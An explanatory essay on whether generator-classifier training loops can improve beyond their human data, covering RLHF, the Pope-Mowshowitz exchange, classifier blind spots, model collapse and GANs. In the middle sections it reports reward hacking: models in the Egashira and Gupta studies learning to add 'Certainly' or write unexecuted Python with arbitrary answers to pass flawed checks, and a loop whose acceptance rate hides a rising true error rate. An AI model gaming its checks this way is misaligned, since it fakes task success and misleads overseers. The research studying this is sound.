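# Can a generator-classifier loop trained on human-made examples keep improving without new human data?

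## The loop and the claim that its classifier limits it

A generative model is a program that produces outputs such as text, images or game moves. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts step by step to bring the outputs closer to a target. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained on human writing. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that in this stage, called pre-training, the model learns to predict which words most likely follow a given prompt. Sampling means drawing an output from the trained model. Because the model gives a probability to each of many possible continuations, two samples for the same prompt usually differ, and one is often better than the other. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, either on selected examples or to raise a reward, which is a number that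 grades an output.

A model can train on its own outputs because some are better than others. The generator, which is the model developers want to improve, produces many outputs. A classifier grades them, the developers retrain the generator on those with good grades, and the process repeats. Each repetition is called a round. The classifier may be another trained model, a person, a program or the rules of a game. Research papers also call it a discriminator, verifier, reward model or judge.

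The most familiar case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators rank outputs, and developers train a reward model on the combined rankings. The reward model then grades new outputs while the generator learns to score higher. The steps after the ranking can run without the annotators.

A common view is that, without new human data, the generator can get no better than the people who supplied the examples, because the classifier learned from them what counts as good. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton hold a strong version of this view. In a passage reproduced in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that relying on human prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". By prejudgement they mean an expert looking at an action and deciding whether it is good. An expert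 who doesn't recognize a better strategy will rate it poorly, and the agent will drop it.

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues the opposite, that human performance on a task is not an upper bound for a language model, because models train on far more text than any person reads and because reinforcement learning can teach them to give helpful answers that no human has had to demonstrate. The second reason describes the generator-classifier loop itself, so the two sides disagree about what the same loop can do.

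### Pope's loop and Mowshowitz's reply

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, described the general form of the loop in an online exchange with the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Pope starts with a model M and a dataset D. After training on D, M produces samples with roughly the range of ability found in D. Developers then add a classifier C that can usefully distinguish M's better samples from its worse ones. They sample from M, keeping only the samples that C scores highly, until they have enough for a new dataset, D′. A model M′ trained on D′ will typically produce samples as good as those selected from M. M′ can then replace M for the next round. If C was a fine-tuned copy of M, developers can also make a new classifier C′ from M′, and the classifier may improve along with the generator.

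Only the classifier (C) selects which outputs the loop keeps. Without it, the loop would train a model on its own unfiltered output, which tends to reduce the quality and variety of what the model produces. Researchers call this model collapse.

In Pope's description, the loop's gains last as long as higher scores go with better outputs. He doesn't mention a human ceiling. He thinks that in most domains the scores eventually drift away from the qualities that make an output good, ending the gains. He treats board games and pure mathematics as exceptions, since the rules of chess always determine who won and a program can check a proof. For scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies, he sees no comparable test that is both reliable and easy to run.

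Mowshowitz answered, in a comment he marked as rough, that the procedure yields a model that maximises C. M will therefore inherit C's flaws, along with any way of exploiting C, and he saw no reason to think that later rounds would remove them. He expected them to grow. On his view the method is safe to repeat only if C stands up to M at every round, which he expected mostly in rare domains such as chess. (A formal relative of his first point appears in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), which proves that repeated retraining on filtered outputs converges to the verifier's own knowledge.)

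Pope and Mowshowitz agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both expect a plateau in most domains. When the classifier C is wrong, Pope expects improvement to stop, while Mowshowitz expects further rounds to do damage. They also differ on how good C has to be. Pope wrote that a system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at generating good ones. Mowshowitz thought it only had to tell them apart well enough to be useful. Simple arithmetic settles some of this, but the claim about human ceilings needs examining first.

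### Two links and three ceilings

The claim that the classifier limits the loop to human level depends on two assumptions: that the classifier is no better than its training data, and that the generator is no better than the classifier. If the first is false, the classifier can reward work that is better than its human examples. If the second is false, a classifier stuck at human level might still train a generator past that level.

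There are ordinary reasons to doubt A. If eleven annotators each label an output correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 92% of the time. A classifier fitted to many such labels can become more accurate than the individual annotators in much the same way. This gain disappears if the annotators share a mistake. For example, if all eleven treat a confident tone as a sign of truth, their vote repeats the error and the classifier learns it.

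A second reason is that judging is often easier than doing. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on Meta's language model of that name, says that when a model learns by imitating written answers, its performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". When annotators compare two answers instead, they can give useful feedback on writing that they could not have produced. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same point about preference annotation. The Llama 2 report is the developers' account of their own project, and its suggestion that RLHF drives the superior writing of language models is a conjecture. Still, it shows that a model trained on human data may be learning from human verdicts on essays, which do not limit it in the way that imitating human essays does.

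Link B has a different problem. It compares how often a classifier's verdicts are right with how often a generator's outputs are good, and these are different quantities. There is no obvious reason why the second can't exceed the first, and it can exceed it by a lot.

The claim could also refer to any of three ceilings. Suppose the training set is human essays whose quality runs from 2 to 8, with an average of 5. A faithful imitator produces essays that average 5, so the first ceiling is the average human example, but it applies only if nobody selects among the outputs. If the loop keeps the best samples and retrains the generator on them, the generator moves towards 8, the best human example, which is the cap that *Llama 2* describes for imitation. The third ceiling is the point where the classifier stops scoring better outputs higher. Say the generator occasionally produces a 9. If the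 classifier scores it above an 8, the loop can pass every essay it started from. If the two get the same score, retraining won't favour the 9, and if a showy 6 scores higher than either, the generator will learn to produce showy 6s. This third ceiling is the one that limits a loop with a classifier, and it can be above the best human example or below the average one.

### A worked example

The following arithmetic uses a hypothetical system in which every output is either correct or wrong and each new generator reproduces the accepted outputs exactly. If 60% of the accepted outputs are correct, so are 60% of the next generator's outputs.

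Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time and a classifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the classifier accepts 180 of the 200 correct ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69.2% of the new training set is correct. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong outputs by nine, so the next two rounds give 95.3% and 99.5%. The generator's accuracy approaches 100% even though the classifier makes mistakes in every round.

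The generator also reaches high accuracy with a much worse classifier, one that accepts 60% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones and is therefore right only 60% of the time. The ratio of correct to wrong outputs now grows by half each round, and the generator passes 99% accuracy in round 15. If link B is a statement about error rates, this is a counterexample, and Mowshowitz's weaker requirement that the classifier have some useful ability to discriminate is the right one.

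The better classifier could also have a blind spot, a kind of bad output that it accepts as often as correct ones. If 5% of the initial outputs are of this kind and everything else stays the same, the correct share rises to 60.0%, then 77.1%, then 79.7%, but never passes 80%. The 200 correct outputs and the 50 in the blind spot survive at the same rate, so more rounds can't change the four-to-one ratio between them.

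Finally, suppose the classifier accepts blind-spot outputs every time and correct ones still 90% of the time. The first rounds look much the same, at 59.0%, 73.8% and 74.2%. Then the share falls to 72.4%, and by round 20 it is 32.7%. By round 27 the generator is worse than it was at the start.

| Correct outputs after | No blind spot | Blind spot accepted as often as correct outputs | Blind spot always accepted |
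|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Round 1 | 69.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Round 2 | 95.3% | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| Round 3 | 99.5% | 79.7% | 74.2% |
| Round 4 | 99.9% | 80.0% | 72.4% |
| Round 20 | 100% | 80.0% | 32.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Classifier's accuracy on the initial outputs | 90% | 86% | 85.5% |

The bottom row matters most. The three classifiers are nearly equally accurate on the initial outputs, with half a percentage point between the second and the third, but they lead to 100%, 80% and zero. The classifier that is right only 60% of the time, but whose errors follow no pattern, beats the one that is right 86% of the time. Consistent errors set the ceiling, and average accuracy is a poor guide to where it is.

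Pope and Mowshowitz each described a real case. The middle column shows Pope's plateau, where the score stops tracking quality and the gains end. The right-hand column shows Mowshowitz's amplification. The only difference is that the classifier scores bad outputs as high as good ones in the first case and slightly higher in the second.

In general, if a kind of output has initial share $p_i$ and the classifier accepts it at rate $a_i$, its share after $n$ rounds is

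$$p_i(n) = \frac{p_i\,a_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j^{\,n}}$$

and whatever has the highest acceptance rate wins in the end, however rare it was at first. One exception is built into the formula. A kind of output with an initial share of zero stays at zero, so this generator can only become more consistent at things it already does.

### The same pattern in trained models

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the first case for a method in current use, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward there comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running a program against tests. At each step the model produces a group of answers to one problem and the check gives each answer 0 or 1. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, and the update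 makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $J$ is the rate at which the check accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. As long as $J$ is positive, $p$ shrinks towards zero. Errors in the check slow this down without changing where it ends, hence "rate, not fate". At $J = 0$ nothing systematic happens, and below zero the wrong answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python code and flipped rewards at random, accuracy went from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

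In the worked example $J$ starts well above zero in all three cases, at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.74, but it falls to zero or below in two of them because the mix of wrong outputs changes. Each round removes wrong outputs that the classifier can catch, so a growing share of those that remain are ones it accepts. In the second case $J$ falls to zero and progress stops. In the third it turns negative after round 3 and settles at −0.1. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates can drift during training and that their equation then gives only the direction of movement at each moment. They also find the same barrier at zero, since training has nothing to amplify if the model never produces a correct answer to a problem.

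*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of consistent errors in a real model. Egashira and colleagues trained two small language models on sums with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers can always be checked exactly. With an exact check as the reward, both models went from roughly 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then added known errors to the check. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

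A check that accepted any output containing a chosen word did lasting harm, and how much depended on the word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports final scores of 85.6% correct with a check that didn't have this flaw, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". In the "Certainly" run, the model mostly just added the word to the start of its usual working. In the "python" run, it began writing Python-like code that was never executed, followed by an arbitrary number as the answer.

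Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the triggering pattern appears before training and by what they call its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that the exact check would have given to outputs containing the pattern. Common patterns led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and tended to produce a plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage faded away and did no harm. In the worked example, any error with the top acceptance rate eventually dominates, even if it starts out rare, so the example is too pessimistic about rare blind spots.

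In one run, the check accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side, and the models reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then changed the check to accept near misses on one side only. Although the new check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start and was the better classifier by ordinary measures, training ended up worse, apparently because the one-sided reward pushed the models to overshoot or undershoot.

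Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, reach the same view, that the structure of a classifier's errors matters more than their rate. One model in their survey rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test with the rewards randomly flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% were randomly flipped, and if the amount of training is fixed, errors that slow learning can leave a model permanently worse. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

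The worked example also assumes that the blind spot is the same fraction of the generator's initial errors for every generator. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. In the study, the same classifier, a cheap OpenAI model, checked school mathematics answers from generators of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest generator and 55% of those from one 28 times as large. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to spot. If the same holds within a single loop, the classifier will miss a larger share of the generator's errors as the generator improves.

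Rajput and colleagues could not test that directly, because the generator got worse in their loop. Their loop also differed from Pope's, in that a stronger model wrote replacements for the rejected answers and the generator trained on those. A loop's own statistics can hide such a decline. In the third case of the worked example, the classifier accepts 30.5% of outputs in round 1 and 96.5% in round 20, when two thirds of them are wrong, so the loop would look successful to anyone watching only the acceptance rate. In Rajput and colleagues' experiment, the classifier's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true rate moved between 14% and 32%. This was a single training run from a small company, and another run could easily go differently, though a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance.

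## Retraining with no classifier: model collapse

If developers take the classifier out of Pope's loop, every output goes into the next training set. In the worked example, the generator would stay at its initial 20% correct, because it copies its training set exactly. But real generators learn from a limited number of samples, and each round adds copying errors to those of earlier rounds. The loop can improve only if a classifier more than makes up for these errors.

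### How copying errors build up

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trace model collapse to three sources of error. The main one is sampling error. A finite sample never quite matches the distribution it came from, so a model fitted to the sample also learns its chance deviations from that distribution. Larger samples reduce this error.

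Another source of error is the model's limited capacity. A model that can only represent a single bell curve fits two-peaked data badly, however many samples it gets, and will often produce values from the gap between the peaks. On its own, this error happens only once, since the next model can copy a single bell curve perfectly. The remaining source is training error, which persists even with unlimited data and a large enough model because the training procedure has its own biases. These errors sometimes cancel, but more often they compound, because each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, and nothing in that output marks the mistakes.

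Sampling error removes rare outputs first. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 samples a round and its successor copies their proportions exactly. An output with a probability of 1 in 100 has a 0.004% chance of being missing from the sample. For an output with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 37%. Once an output is missing from a sample, no later generator can produce it.

Shumailov and colleagues show that if this retraining continues long enough, only one output remains, and each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. So the generator that starts at 20% correct has a 20% chance of ending up always right and an 80% chance of ending up always wrong. The average over many such loops stays at 20%, because nothing in them favours correct outputs.

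Reaching that end state can take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Public text alone is roughly a quadrillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that scale, the formula, taken at face value, implies that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare outputs would start disappearing much sooner.

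### Refitting a normal distribution

The rate of loss is easy to derive when the outputs are numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ in round $t$. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so here it measures variety. The generator produces $n$ numbers, $x_1$ to $x_n$. The next generator is the normal distribution that fits them by maximum likelihood, meaning the one that makes those numbers most probable. Its mean is the sample average $\bar{x}$ and its variance is

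$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu_t)^2 - (\bar{x}-\mu_t)^2$$

On average, the sum on the right contributes $\sigma_t^2$. The term subtracted from it averages $\sigma_t^2/n$, which is the variance of a mean of $n$ independent draws. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

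The shrinkage comes from measuring spread around the sample's own average, which fits the sample better than the true mean does. With $n = 100$, expected variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds and to 0.7% after 500.

A single loop usually loses more variance than this, because a few runs keep a large variance and pull the average up. With $n = 100$, a typical run has about 13% of its variance left after 100 rounds.

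Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which removes the shrinkage on average. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The average variance stays constant only because fewer and fewer runs have larger and larger variances. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly argues that averages are a poor guide, because developers care about the one sequence of models they actually train. *Context Collapse* (2026) also favors results that describe almost every run.

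### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, fine-tuning Meta's small OPT-125m on Wikipedia text. This lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation for each 64-token block of the original text, and they trained the next model on these continuations.

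The researchers report that performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when none of the original text was kept. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the results in an earlier version of the paper as perplexity rising, then levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor. The damage looks worse in the text itself than in the perplexity scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model wrote about architecture, with some muddled dates, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

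Later models produced more of the text that was most probable under the original model, as expected from the loss of rare outputs. They also produced some text that the original model would practically never have written, so they were adding errors of their own. The models chose their continuations by beam search, which probably made the loss of variety larger. Beam search looks for highly probable text instead of drawing at random, so it favours common phrases even without retraining. A penalty on repetition didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

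Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran similar loops on image generators, with one type of model producing faces and another producing handwritten digits. They trained each model from scratch in every round. They measured quality by how many generated images fell within the range of real ones, and diversity by how much of that range the generated images covered. Both measures fell when each model trained only on its predecessor's images. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger each round, and the digits were illegible by the tenth round.

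They then repeated the loop with a setting that makes a generator favour typical images over unusual ones, which developers often use because the results look better. The digits stayed legible this time, but they lost variety faster, until the model was producing essentially one version of each digit. The setting, a crude form of selection, stopped the visible decay, but the generator still lost most of what it had learned from the real data.

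Alemohammad and colleagues also tried adding real images to the training data. A fixed set of real images slowed the decline but, they concluded, could not prevent it. Adding new real images in every round could prevent the decline. In simulations with normal distributions, adding a modest amount of synthetic data to the new real data even helped, because the synthetic data carried information from real samples that earlier models were trained on.

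### Keeping the original data

Both groups' most severe results come from loops that throw away the old data each round. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* dismisses the collapse results as inapplicable to real training because nobody trains models from the web this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the internet isn't deleted whenever a model finishes training. This objection is fair for training on web data, but weaker for Pope's loop, which does replace the old data each round.

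In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two approaches: replacing the training data each round and adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. In each round, the latest model generated a new dataset of the same size, and they trained the next model either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far.

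They measured the loss on held-out stories, which is the logarithm of perplexity. With replacement, the smallest model's loss rose from 1.82 to 2.39 in round 4 and 2.91 in round 10. With accumulation, it was 1.74 in round 4. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data, since the loss reached only 2.18 in a run that replaced all the data but let the synthetic dataset grow to the same size as the accumulated one.

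The loss fell from 1.82 to 1.74 without new human data, but longer training could easily account for the whole drop. By round 4 the accumulating model trains on four times as much text, and therefore for more steps. In a version with a fifth of the data, four rounds of accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while giving the first model three passes over its real data instead of one lowered it to 1.99.

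Accumulation did less well with images. A face generator's error still rose slowly, and glasses and other accessories largely disappeared from its faces, so keeping the original data doesn't always preserve rare outputs.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, where the "generator" is a rule that predicts a number from $d$ inputs. People supply $T$ labelled examples to begin with. In each round the current rule labels the same inputs again, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added, and a new rule is the best fit to the labels. Earlier work had shown that if the new labels replace the old ones, the expected error after $n$ fits is

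$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

Every round adds one more helping of noise and nothing removes the earlier ones. If the labels accumulate instead, those from round $i$ are only one part in $i$ of the training set when they arrive. Their noise moves the fitted rule by $1/i$ as much, and since the error is a squared distance, they add $1/i^2$ to it:

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

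The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so the error never rises more than about 64% above its starting value, however many rounds follow. If developers replace the data but generate a larger dataset each round, the noise from round $i$ adds $1/i$, and that sum grows slowly without limit.

| Error as a multiple of the first model's | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
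|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| Round 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

No entry in the table is below 1. With accumulation, the error still grows every round, but by less each time, so the first model remains the best. "Avoiding collapse" here means that the total increase in error is limited.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond regression. If a second dataset contains no information about the true distribution beyond what was in the first, then for any estimate made from the second, there is one made from the first alone that is at least as good. It is found by averaging the second estimate over all the synthetic datasets the first model might have produced. Under the usual convex measures of error, this averaging never makes the estimate worse. The averaged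 estimate may require a different fitting method from the one developers used, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a badly trained model gains from another round of training.

Fresh data limits the growth in error. In their simplified model of next-word prediction, with 100 samples in every round, the error approaches 100 times its starting value when all the retraining data is synthetic. If each sample has a 10% chance of coming from the true distribution, the error levels off at about five times its starting value. If the number of samples also grows without limit, the error goes to zero. When Bakshi and Chakraborty trained a small GPT-2 model on film plots, accumulating data across rounds kept it from deteriorating much, but perplexity improved only in a run that received new human-written plots every round.

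Fresh information could also come from sources other than new examples, such as human feedback, which Bakshi and Chakraborty mention. Their theorem doesn't cover a classifier that provides information about what is good that the generator lacks, so we can't use the result for unfiltered loops to determine what happens in filtered ones.

### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions in use. Three concern the error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: vanishing variance, the loss of rare examples, the merging or loss of distinct groups, and outputs that the real data never contained. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

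These differences explain some of the disagreements. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, the distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had gone up. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also reading the graph correctly, said that accumulation had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

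Even a single theorem can involve more than one definition of collapse. In the result for normal distributions with the $n-1$ correction, the variance vanishes and the distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean drifts away at random, not because the variance vanishes.

They forecast that models trained on a growing mix of real and synthetic data won't fail catastrophically but will lose some rare material, though how much and how fast is unclear. Schaeffer is also a lead author of the accumulation paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of it. But other papers, including *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), also describe the terminology as unsettled. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model trained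 only on synthetic data needn't collapse if the model producing that data is stable.

This research is also hard to apply to a loop with a classifier, because most of the definitions of collapse treat the original distribution as the target, and a successful loop is supposed to move away from it. If a generator started with essays scoring from 2 to 8 and ended up writing only 8s, several of the eight definitions would count that as collapse, though a reader who wanted good essays might call it success. Scores on tasks with right answers avoid this problem, but most of the early work didn't use them.

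### Repeated training on OLMo-2

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-2, an openly available family of language models whose original training text is also public. The versions used had 7 and 13 billion parameters, at least 50 times as many as OPT-125m. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. It started each text with no prompt, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The researchers measured both the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, and perplexity on the original training text.

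| Model and length of real prompt | Average test score, start → round 3 | Perplexity, start → round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 59.9 → 58.6 | 11.04 → 11.84 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 → 58.4 | 11.04 → 11.99 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 → 59.0 | 11.04 → 12.01 |
| 13B, none | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.24 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 → 63.1 | 9.61 → 10.07 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.12 |

The average score fell in every round of every run. Perplexity ended worse in all six runs, although the larger model without prompts briefly improved to 9.32 after its first round. The declines in score are small, at most 2.2 points, but three rounds isn't many. The 13B model lost more than the 7B one, so starting from a better model didn't help.

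To check that the training settings weren't to blame, Nakamura and colleagues also trained each model on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second training stage. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6, while the 13B model's stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5 after a round of training on its own text. They also used GPT-4o to judge whether the synthetic text or the original was better training material. For the unprompted 7B model, it chose the original 86% of the time in round 1 and 98% in round 3. Their measure of diversity had no consistent relationship with the test scores.

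The researchers did test a filter. They had the 7B model generate three billion tokens without prompts, sorted the texts by the perplexity the model assigned to them, and trained it on the lowest, middle or highest third. After one round, the average test scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.9 at the start and 59.5 after a round with no filter. The lowest and middle thirds roughly preserved the starting score, but none of the three improved it. Perplexity on the original text got worse in all three cases.

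This filter is technically a classifier, but not the kind Pope meant. A model's perplexity on its own text measures how predictable the text is, and a dull or repetitive passage can be very predictable. The filter also ran for only one round, on one model. The study is strong evidence about retraining without selection, at least for models of this size, but weak evidence about loops with a useful classifier.

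Nakamura and colleagues think the self-improvement other researchers report probably comes from pipelines that people designed, with carefully written prompts, sampling suited to the task or quality filters, which "inject external intelligence into the loop". Their experiments fit this view but don't test it, because none of them used such a pipeline. The phrase covers very different kinds of help. A person can write a prompt or a filter once and use it for many rounds, whereas new examples or ratings take more human work every time.

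## Classifiers that separate human examples from generated ones

The perplexity filter in the OLMo-2 study could not distinguish good text from predictable text. A classifier trained on human examples has more information to use. In the most literal version of the loop, the classifier learns to separate human examples from the generator's outputs, and the generator learns to produce outputs that the classifier labels as human. Resemblance to human work is then the only standard of quality, so if any version of the loop cannot exceed human quality, it should be this one.

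### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this design, now known as a GAN. The generator turns random numbers into an output such as an image. The classifier takes a real or generated example $x$ and returns $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the training data. Each round of training first updates the classifier on a mixture of real and generated examples, then updates the generator so that its outputs get higher values of $D$.

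Pope's loop selects among finished outputs. A GAN's classifier is a neural network, so the training procedure can instead calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the classifier's score and adjust the generator accordingly. A GAN can therefore learn to produce images it had no chance of producing before, which selection alone can't do. The classifier also keeps training on the latest generated images, although the human examples stay the same.

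The classifier tries to maximise the following quantity and the generator tries to minimise it:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ under the human data and under the generator. A single output contributes $p_{\text{data}}\log D + p_{\text{gen}}\log(1-D)$ to $V$. This is largest where its derivative with respect to $D$ is zero, which means $p_{\text{data}}/D = p_{\text{gen}}/(1-D)$, so the best possible classifier is

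$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

If an image is three times as common in the human data as in the generator's output, $D^*$ is 0.75. Substituting $D^*$ into $V$ gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by matching the human distribution exactly. At that point $D^*$ is 1/2 for every output, and the classifier can do no better than chance. No change to the generator would improve its score, so the classifier gives it no further training signal.

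This classifier estimates how likely an example is to be human-made, not how good it is. In the earlier example, the human essays range in quality from 2 to 8. No human wrote a 9, so $D^*$ for a 9 is zero, the same as for gibberish. If 10% of the human essays are 8s and the generator writes only 8s, each of its essays gets $0.1/(0.1+1)$, or about 9%, while a 2 would get 100% because the generator never writes one. Training would push this generator to write worse essays until it produced each quality level as often as people do, which limits its average quality to the human average.

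The proof assumes models of unlimited capacity and a classifier that reaches its optimum at every step. Real GANs often meet neither condition. Goodfellow and colleagues warn, for instance, that a generator trained too long against an outdated classifier may map many different random inputs to the same output.

### When the classifier memorises its examples

The formula uses the distribution that the human examples came from, but the classifier is trained on only a finite sample of it. A classifier with enough capacity can memorize the sample, labeling each training image "real" and everything else "fake", including real photographs outside the sample. The generator then learns little about what makes a photograph look real.

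In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), Karras, Aittala and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator from NVIDIA, on subsets of a set of 70,000 photographs of faces. They mainly measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Every run began the same way, with FID falling, but FID eventually started to rise, and it rose earlier in runs with fewer images. Without augmentation, the results were generally poor with fewer than 30,000 images.

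As training went on, the classifier scored real photographs from outside its training set more and more like generated images. Its feedback came to depend on only a few features, so the generator could produce images that were nonsensical in other respects. Using a smaller classifier didn't prevent this and generally made the images worse.

To make the training images harder for the classifier to memorise, Karras and colleagues randomly flipped, rotated, shifted or recoloured the images it saw, both real and generated. The generator might then learn to produce distorted images. Suppose each image has a probability $p$ of being turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees, including zero. If a share $u$ of the generator's faces are upright, the classifier sees an upright share of $(1-p)u + p/4$. At $p = 1$ this is a quarter whatever $u$ is, so the classifier can't penalise upside-down faces.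 At $p = 0.8$ it is 40% for a generator whose faces are all upright and 25% for one that ignores orientation, so the classifier can still tell them apart. Karras and colleagues found that the generator was unlikely to learn the distortions when $p$ was below about 0.8. Their method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), raises $p$ when the classifier's scores show signs of memorisation and lowers it otherwise.

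The table shows their results on small datasets, measured with an FID-like metric that is unbiased even with few images. Lower scores are again better.

| Training images | Without ADA | With ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,336 faces from works in an art museum | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| 1,944 overlapping crops of breast cancer tissue | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| 5,153 cats | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| 4,739 dogs | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| 4,738 wild animals | 0.77 | 0.45 |

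The gains are large where the original generator did badly. The dog and wild animal sets are almost the same size, yet their scores without ADA differ by a factor of twelve, so the scores depend on more than the number of examples.

However, ADA doesn't remove the dependence on data. In Karras and colleagues' run with 2,000 faces, $p$ rose past the safe limit and FID began to get worse again, although *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, reports that overfitting no longer occurred even on small datasets. Karras and colleagues write that augmentation "is not a substitute for real data". *StyleGAN-Human* (2022), which generated pictures of whole people, supports this. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 training images improved FID by 42%, and ADA helped below 40,000 images but could not fully make up for the missing ones.

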